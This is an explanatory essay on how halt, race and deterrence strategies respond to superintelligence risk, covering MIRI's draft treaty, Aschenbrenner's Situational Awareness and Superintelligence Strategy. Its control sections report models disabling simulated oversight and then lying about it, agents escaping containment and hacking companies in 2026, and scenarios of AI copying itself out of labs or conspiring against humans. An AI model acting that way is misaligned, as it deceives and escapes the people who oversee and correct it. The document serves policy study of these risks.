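# Racing, deterrence or a halt: how national-security arguments answer the risk of superintelligent AI

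## The shared warning about superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2023, many prominent AI scientists and the heads of several companies that build the most advanced systems have warned that AI could cause human extinction. People who accept the warning give governments incompatible advice. Some want a halt to the development of more capable AI, enforced by international agreement. Others want the United States to build superintelligence first, through a government-led project. A third group wants rival powers to use threats of sabotage to deter each other from building it.

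Those who advocate a government project or deterrence write mostly about rivals and military power, but they also warn that AI might escape human control. They describe the danger in much the same way as those who want a halt, and disagree with them mainly about how likely the worst outcome is and what anyone can do about it.

### Basic terms

Developers train a modern AI model by using software to adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well on the data and tasks it is given. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model without having to train it, so theft is a constant worry in this debate. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning chips and computing time. Chips are physical objects that governments can count and withhold, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares their strategic importance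 to that of uranium in the nuclear age.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including AI research. Definitions vary slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term for a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the threshold at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures progress towards it on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, using the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people. The ability to do AI research matters most to the argument about risk. An AI that could do the whole job of an AI researcher would matter a great deal even if it could not yet run a biology laboratory or control a robot.

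Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Whose intentions should prevail is a separate question, and a system nobody can steer is a problem whatever the answer. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems.

### How AI research could speed itself up

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any rapid progress that follows once AI systems do AI research.

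The best-known modern version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In one of them, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that AI algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, or ten times every two years. A few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory sustain that pace. Once AI can do their job, the laboratory can run as many copies as its chips allow, which he estimates could equal perhaps 100 million human researchers. If the copies made progress only ten times as fast as people do, they would fit a decade of advances into a year. Efficiency would then rise 100,000-fold, a gain he compares to the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2023.

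Hendrycks and colleagues reach the same tenfold figure with smaller numbers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Working around the clock, the copies would do the labour of a million researchers. They call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and use "intelligence explosion" only when the recursion is fast and does not soon level off.

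Both calculations assume that a vast increase in labour produces a far smaller increase in speed, and how much smaller is judged rather than measured. The main reason to expect a smaller increase is that AI researchers have to run experiments, and copying the researchers does not supply more chips to run them on. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck, but he replies that automated researchers would waste much less compute. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could save a factor of three to ten on most projects. He also grants that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would cause a delay of a couple of years. The objection he finds most compelling, from his friend James Bradbury, is that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning yet add little to progress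 at the leading laboratories, which would be odd if more research effort drove that progress.

A slower intelligence explosion would weaken the case for alarm without removing it. People would have longer to notice and repair a misbehaving system, but they would still need to know how to repair it.

### Why control might fail

Developers in 2024 steered their models mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person rates the model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. The method works as long as the rater can tell good from bad. In his essay *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner imagines a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A rater could not tell whether that code contained a hidden backdoor, and so would have no reliable basis for rewarding or penalising it.

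The difficulty would arise early in an intelligence explosion. AI abilities are uneven, so by the time a system matches human researchers at their hardest task, it will probably exceed them at many others, including coding and mathematics. The people checking its work would therefore be unable to fully judge even the first automated researchers.

Poor supervision matters because training by trial and error reinforces whatever succeeds. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a model trained to run a business and make money. Fraud, deception and the pursuit of power can all be profitable, so the model may learn them unless someone detects and penalises them. He wants to add "side-constraints" such as honesty and obedience to the law, but he says nobody yet knows how to instil even these in a system much smarter than its supervisors.

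Experiments on existing systems give the worry some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then produced false statements about what they had done.

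These cases show that a system can satisfy its evaluators without doing what they wanted, and the rest of the argument depends on that possibility. They are small and staged, however, and do not establish how a superintelligence would behave.

According to the same report, loss of control would require three conditions, so a misaligned model alone would not be enough. The conditions are AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. In February 2026 the report's contributors judged that existing systems did not meet the first condition, mainly because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) failed at long tasks. They also noted that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have more than doubled again by December, so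 their judgment of capability is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Their description of alignment, the remedy, as "an open scientific problem" has held up better.

### Why a failure might be permanent

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the cause. An intelligence explosion could rule out that method. Aschenbrenner expects AI to go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in perhaps less than a year. In that time, RLHF would stop working, and the typical failure would change from a chatbot making an offensive remark to a system copying itself out of the laboratory and attacking military networks. The first serious failure anyone noticed could be a catastrophe. Current models do much of their reasoning in readable text, where a supervisor can look for signs of deception, but he also thinks their successors will almost certainly reason in some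 more efficient form that people cannot read.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can test the later stages of a recursion at full scale without running the risk the test is meant to measure. They write that there may be only one chance, because people who have lost control cannot go back to a safer configuration.

They describe two other routes to the same end. One person could deliberately release a capable AI agent without safeguards. Or people could gradually lose control without any hostile act, as companies and armies that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, until switching the systems off would do as much harm as switching off the power grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this gradual loss separately, as "passive" loss of control. It could happen without an intelligence explosion or a scheming AI, and better alignment of individual systems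 might not prevent it.

### How much of this the national-security authors accept

Aschenbrenner opens *Superalignment* by calling reliable control of AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem". He had spent the previous year working on the problem at OpenAI. If it stays unsolved, he sees no particular reason to expect superintelligences to keep obeying humans in the long run, and he thinks they might conspire to cut humans out. He thinks current preparations rely "way too much on luck".

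He also writes "I am not a doomer." He believes the problem is solvable, expects AI systems to do much of the work of solving it, and thinks misaligned superintelligence is probably not the largest danger. He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars, and a dictatorship that superintelligence would make permanent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more pessimistic. They write that if people start a recursion at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default". Their strategy is meant to keep states from starting such a recursion in a bid for dominance. They cite the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, and Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. They want a limit near that figure for AI, but fear that governments in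 a race would accept a risk above ten per cent.

For comparison, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, expects disaster on the present course. Its 2024 strategy update called it very unlikely that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The shared warning therefore describes what could happen and why, but includes no agreed probability. Many experts do not share it. Some of those cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

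### From a common statement to rival strategies

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation that Hendrycks directs, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed. Leaders of Meta did not, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

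The sentence describes a danger but no remedy, which helps explain how rival chief executives and their critics could all sign it. In the press release, Hendrycks said reducing the risk would take global action, and cited the world's cooperation on nuclear weapons as proof that such action was possible.

MIRI changed course in the same year. Its founders had set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. By the end of 2020 it said its latest research push had "largely failed". In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and MIRI's first objective became an international agreement to halt progress. The institute said it had lost hope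 that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that communication and policy now ranked above research.

The national-security texts followed. On June 4, 2024, Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, which Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, calls a book-sized manuscript. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team with Ilya Sutskever, who signed the 2023 statement. In the closing essay, *Parting Thoughts*, he accepts that superintelligence is dangerous but rejects calls to pause and concludes that "America must lead". In March 2025, Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale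 AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium because it could not be enforced, and an American superintelligence project because it would invite attack.

These authors all think a hurried intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, but they reach conflicting conclusions about what to do. MIRI concludes that nobody should start one. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States needs a long lead over its rivals so that it can slow down at the critical moment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that each power has good reason to sabotage the others' attempts at one.

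## The case for halting development

Advocates of a halt appeal to national self-interest as well as to safety. They argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building one first, and its best policy is to prevent anyone, itself included, from building one.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

The first widely signed demand was modest. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include every key developer. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. More than 31,000 people signed,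 but the laboratories did not pause.

Yudkowsky thought six months far too short. In his TIME article of the same month, he wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from first proposal to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) restates the book's thesis that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. The thesis is about present methods and understanding, so it does not rule out a safe superintelligence later.

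In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the ban would be global, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon among the supporters, and the AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates. The institute has since collected more than 134,000 signatures.

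A coalition this broad need not share the book's forecast. The statement doesn't estimate the probability of disaster or specify a means of enforcement, and someone who only wants the public to have a say could sign it. Support for stopping has also spread among people who work on alignment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

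### Why a race would have no winner

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is a statement of MIRI's case that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote. It argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. To support the first claim, it cites the board game Go, where in about a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

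The argument about wrong goals rests on how developers make AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that programmers do not write a model's goals into its code, and nobody can adjust the trained weights by hand to give the model a chosen goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a competitor, or incidentally, while pursuing something that does not require human survival.

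This argument applies whichever country builds superintelligence. In an ordinary arms race, the winner controls its own weapons. A superintelligence that nobody controlled would threaten the country that built it as much as that country's enemies, so winning the race would be as disastrous as losing it. A government that believed this would have the same reason to stop its own project as to stop its rival's.

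The strength of this argument depends on how likely the disaster is. A government that considers it almost certain gains nothing by racing, even against a rival that refuses to stop. A government that puts the chance at 10 per cent may prefer that both sides stop, but may still race if its rival does, because it would rather have a 90 per cent chance of dominating than of being dominated. If the rival reasons the same way, both will race even though each would prefer a mutual halt.

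Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, but they base their policy on the lower figure. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues consider that chance unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely that would kill far fewer people. The argument supports a mutual halt, but each side would still be tempted to cheat, so each needs to see what the other is doing.

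States are also tempted to keep developing AI because they are uncertain where the danger begins. Each step towards superintelligence brings economic and military benefits, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft agreement acknowledges that states do not want to fall behind. A government could believe that superintelligence would kill everyone and still want a model slightly better than its rival's.

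Events in 2026 gave some support to the premise about control. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a look back at the book, recounts how AI agents began "breaking loose" inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not begin to disclose the incidents until the end of that month. The agents were much weaker than a superintelligence, and people recovered from the failures to contain them. These failures are evidence that companies do not reliably control what they build, but weaker evidence on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

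### Stopping alone

A country acting in its own interest has little reason to expect that pausing alone will save it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt that covers every country.

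People who favour a global pause disagree about what a company should do in the meantime. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the view that safety-minded companies must stop regardless of what their competitors do. He fears that they would give up their influence over how the race ends for little or no extra chance of a global pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional unilateral pause, in which a leading company would announce that it had stopped work on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its pause did not lead others to pause. Irving concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following.

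### What the draft agreement would limit

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed account of how a global halt might work. The United States and China would sign first and form an Executive Council that decides unanimously. A technical body under the council would carry out inspections and update the rules.

The main limits apply to training. The draft measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs:

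| Compute used in training | Rule for signatories |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibition |

These limits are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the maximum, and training GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵. The 2023 letter would have frozen training at the level of GPT-4, whereas the draft would forbid new runs a tenth that size. Scher and colleagues favor caution because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better algorithms will make future models at the limit more capable than today's models of the same size.

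Better algorithms would also undermine a limit on compute alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate, which matches Aschenbrenner's, that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without seeking permission. Eventually a household computer would be enough. A single invention can also reduce the compute required suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it about sevenfold.

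The draft would therefore also restrict research. Signatories would ban or supervise work on more capable general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways of spreading training across many sites. Work on specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but see no way to stop progress without them.

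### How each side would check on the other

Software is easy to hide, so the inspectors would focus on chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the few factories that make them and track them to their buyers.

Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Finding the chips that companies and governments already own would be harder. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips, because even a small share of the world's chips could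 be enough for a secret project, and each government would suspect the other of keeping some back.

Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the monitored facilities to confirm what the chips were doing, while engineers tried to develop tamper-resistant devices that could do part of the checking. A developer who wanted to train a model between the two main thresholds would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it. If inspectors could not verify a facility's chips, the facility would have to close.

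Checks on research would rest on weaker evidence. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But ideas take up no space and use no electricity, so a small team that kept its work secret would be much harder to find than a data centre.

### What would happen to a state that refused

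Signatories would first withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from countries outside the agreement. If they had credible evidence that a government or company was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. An attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to others and stop once the forbidden work stopped. The Executive Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

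Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison fits best when the United States and China act together against a third party. If one of them cheated, the council could not condemn it, because every decision needs both countries' votes. The other would have to rely on its own intelligence and forces, as it would without a treaty.

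A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, the remaining members could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate with them. A government determined to race would therefore have little reason to wait out the notice period.

### How long the halt would last

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. They write that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is more definite and proposes that the world delay superintelligence until 2040.

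A long halt gives researchers more time, but it also makes it more likely that someone will find a way to cheat. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to decide whether a secret project is more dangerous than abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Most advocates of a race think governments already face that choice.

### Whether governments would accept it

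Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that armed forces want the abilities a halt is meant to prevent, such as hacking and autonomous operation. They add that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. This objection applies to the 2023 letter, which asked for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify it. The draft agreement addresses the objection more directly, since it is also designed for parties that do not trust each other and provides for inspections backed by force.

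Detecting a violation through inspections would not by itself stop it. Because the chips would remain in working order, a government that expelled the inspectors could quickly start a large training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories would lengthen the time needed to start such a run to perhaps a decade or more. They chose to keep both, despite the greater risk, so that people could go on using existing AI, which they hope will make the agreement easier to accept.

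The point about military demand is harder to answer. A general has no use for a superintelligence that nobody can command, but would have many uses for an obedient system that found weaknesses in enemy networks. Armed forces could keep the models they had, but the limits would rule out more capable general-purpose models, whether or not they were obedient. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would also give up its technological lead and that inspections might expose secrets. They consider these losses worth accepting to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, so their reply will persuade only governments that believe the risk is that large.

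Delay makes an agreement harder to reach. Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement to stop dangerous models before anyone trained them. Once such a model exists, inspectors must also control how people run it, which is more intrusive. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state by March 2026. A halt that began now might therefore need controls that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

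They concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to sign. MIRI expects that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change this, and proposes reaching the agreement in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking chips at home. Later they would warn each other of large training runs and jointly test inspection methods, before negotiating binding limits. In November 2026 Donald Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found little further detail in China's record of their meeting.

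## The case for winning with a government project

Aschenbrenner does not expect rival governments to keep an agreement to halt. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that the United States must reach superintelligence well ahead of China, and he expects it to try through a government project that starts by 2028. A long lead would give the United States military superiority and time to make the technology safe.

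OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, two months before he published the essays. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document, which OpenAI regarded as leaking. He then founded an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, to bet on the growth of AI. Son's (2026) *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* reports that the fund's assets peaked at $45 billion in July 2026 and fell to about $10 billion the same month, when chip shares dropped and lenders demanded more collateral. By November he was exploring plans to rebuild the fund and trade with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

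Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) pointed out that Aschenbrenner was "not a disinterested party". An investor in AI gains when other people expect rapid progress, which is a good reason to check his assumptions. His fund's losses are a poor test of those assumptions, because borrowing can ruin an investor even when his long-term forecast is right.

### The argument in outline

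The essays fill 165 pages. Their central argument has six steps:

1. By 2027, AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.
2. Automated research would then produce superintelligence, probably within about a year and at most within a few.
3. A lead of between a few months and a few years would give one state a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
4. China could compete by building more power capacity and by stealing American algorithms or model weights.
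5. If a dictatorship won, its rule could become permanent.
6. The United States and its allies must therefore win, by a margin wide enough to let them proceed carefully.

The conclusion depends on all the earlier steps. A one-year lead would matter much less if superintelligence took decades to follow AGI, and the United States could win without hurrying if China could not compete.

### From trendlines to superintelligence

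Aschenbrenner extrapolates his forecast for 2027 from the progress of OpenAI's models. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. Between the two, OpenAI increased the compute it used in training by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000. Better algorithms made each unit of compute 10 to 100 times as productive. Developers also found ways to let models use abilities they already had, for example by having them reason step by step or giving them software tools. Aschenbrenner calls this "unhobbling".

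Growth in "effective compute" is the growth in compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Aschenbrenner expects effective compute to rise about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, and a second improvement as large as the first to follow. His best guess is that algorithmic efficiency will improve 100-fold, so compute would have to grow 1,000-fold. He considers that much growth in compute plausible, but only 100-fold growth very likely.

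Aschenbrenner also warned that developers were running out of internet text to train on, which could stall progress unless they found new methods. In Lawfare, Kannegieter objected that the forecast relied on several "leaps of faith". Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judged in May 2026 that most of the technical forecasts he examined had come true, gained support or stayed on course.

The military argument depends more on what superintelligent researchers would do next than on AI research itself. Aschenbrenner expects them to solve robotics, which he regards as mainly a software problem. Robots could then build factories that produced more robots, and the economy might grow by 30 per cent a year or more. He admits that regulation and public resistance would slow this growth, but thinks competition might force governments to remove obstacles to military production.

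### What the Gulf War shows

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, although attacking entrenched positions normally takes three to five times the defender's numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and stealth aircraft.

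He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead would equal more than ten years of ordinary progress. A lead of two or three years would be enough to recreate the gap between the coalition and Iraq.

The Gulf War shows that better weapons can destroy a large conventional army with few casualties for the side that has them, even when they involve no mysterious new science. It is not evidence that superintelligence would open such a gap, because Aschenbrenner's comparison already assumes a faster rate of progress. The coalition had also already built its weapons and trained people to use them. A country that only had better designs would still need time to manufacture, test and deploy them, so his estimate relies on the robot factories arriving quickly. Military superiority also does not always achieve a political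 aim. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Afghanistan, but it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't show whether a technological lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner relies on speculation about future weapons to argue that it could. Better sensors might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones might slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of 300 missiles.

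Even at that rate of success, three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through. An attacker would have to find and disable almost every weapon at the first attempt, without being able to rehearse against the real defences. Aschenbrenner replies that a billion superintelligent scientists would invent methods that no one has yet imagined. That may be true, but it can't be checked in advance, and a government that relied on it would be taking an enormous risk.

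If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. The first superintelligences might disable a rival's forces by hacking, before anyone had built new weapons. This would require the rival's nuclear forces to be vulnerable to hacking, but it would not require an industrial boom.

### How China could catch up

In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models were comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories. He compares China's position to that of Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He expects China to make a similar effort once its leaders understand what AGI would mean for national power. He says the United States should plan on that assumption, though it is weaker than evidence that China had decided to race.

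China's main strength would be construction. Aschenbrenner expects the largest data centres to cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of power. In the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American export controls denied China the best chips, but he estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B offered a third to a half as much performance per dollar as an equivalent Nvidia chip. Since manufacturing the chips is a small part of a data centre's cost, he thinks China could afford the difference.

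Theft could cancel America's advantage in algorithms. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the leading laboratories' secrets could soon be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. Thousands of people had access to them, with almost no background checks, and someone could pass on many of the ideas in a short conversation. He rejects the objection that a thief would lack the practical experience to use the secrets, because Chinese laboratories already know how to train large models and would need only the recipe.

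He worries most that China could steal the weights of the first AI able to automate AI research. China could then run the copy on its own chips and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. It might then overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions.

### Why a defeat might be permanent

Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or rebel. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could end this dependence, and that a dictatorship might then never fall. A single leader could control robots that enforce the law and fight wars, while AI systems assess every citizen's loyalty with near-perfect lie detection.

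He admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might leave other countries alone. He also says he does not know what the right values are, so he defends democracy in order to preserve a society that can experiment and correct its errors, not because its values are better.

He concedes that anyone who controlled superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He trusts American laws, courts and constitutional checks to restrain the winner. His argument therefore supports an American victory only if those checks would still restrain a government that no longer depended on human soldiers.

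### The lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner thinks a narrow victory could be almost as dangerous as a defeat. During an intelligence explosion, developers might see signs that their alignment methods were failing. They might then need to delay for six months, or move much of their compute from improving the AI to making it safe. A country with a long lead could do this and still stay ahead. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

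A six-month pause would leave a country with a two-year lead still 18 months ahead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. He expects a country with the shorter lead to keep racing, whatever its tests showed, because it would fear its rival's superintelligence more than its own.

His claim about military power makes this problem worse. If a few months can decide who dominates the world, a two-month lead may be enough to win and is certainly too valuable to give up. A faster intelligence explosion therefore increases both a government's need for time to work on safety and what it stands to lose by taking that time.

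Aschenbrenner treats security as a safety measure because a thief who copied the weights would remove the lead and, with it, the time to be careful. Strict security would slow research, and a company that accepted a 10 per cent slowdown alone would lose ground to its American competitors. He argues that if every American company accepted the same slowdown, the country would protect all its secrets and still keep most of its speed. He thinks only the government can impose this on every company.

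### Why he rejects a treaty and a pause

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that it could bring military and economic dominance. Each would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would suspect the others of already having one. He calls starting such a programme "breakout" and thinks it would be too easy.

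He illustrates the point with nuclear weapons. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so either could still have retaliated if the other had rushed to build more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. If a lead of months in AI were decisive, an agreement to stop would be unstable in the same way. He adds that some interwar arms limits, including the Washington Naval Treaty, made an already changing situation less stable.

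He says much less about a pause. The closing essay calls an indefinite pause "clearly not the way", mainly because he thinks America must lead. Critics reply that this assumes what he needs to prove, because whether the United States must race depends partly on whether both countries could agree to stop.

The argument about breakout is the best defence of his position, since it applies to a pause as much as to a treaty. It is convincing against an American pause that China did not join, but less so against a mutual halt with inspections, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, because the essays do not consider whether inspectors could detect a violation in time. He estimates that the winning project would need a trillion-dollar data centre and the output of many power stations. He never explains how a government could hide a project of that size from intelligence agencies that he believes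 can steal almost any secret.

His objection is stronger if the halt comes late, when better algorithms have reduced the compute a violator needs, or if it leaves large data centres outside inspectors' control.

### The design of the project

Aschenbrenner presents government control mainly as a prediction. In *IV. The Project*, he recalls that American officials dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020, then shut down the country and spent trillions of dollars within weeks. He expects a similar reversal on AI, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of its abilities or the discovery of Chinese spies in a leading laboratory.

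The government might hire the laboratories as it hires Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the companies that own the data centres. It would not necessarily nationalise them. The laboratories would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. He does not want to repeat the secrecy of the original Manhattan Project, which was hidden even from the vice president, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the officials in charge.

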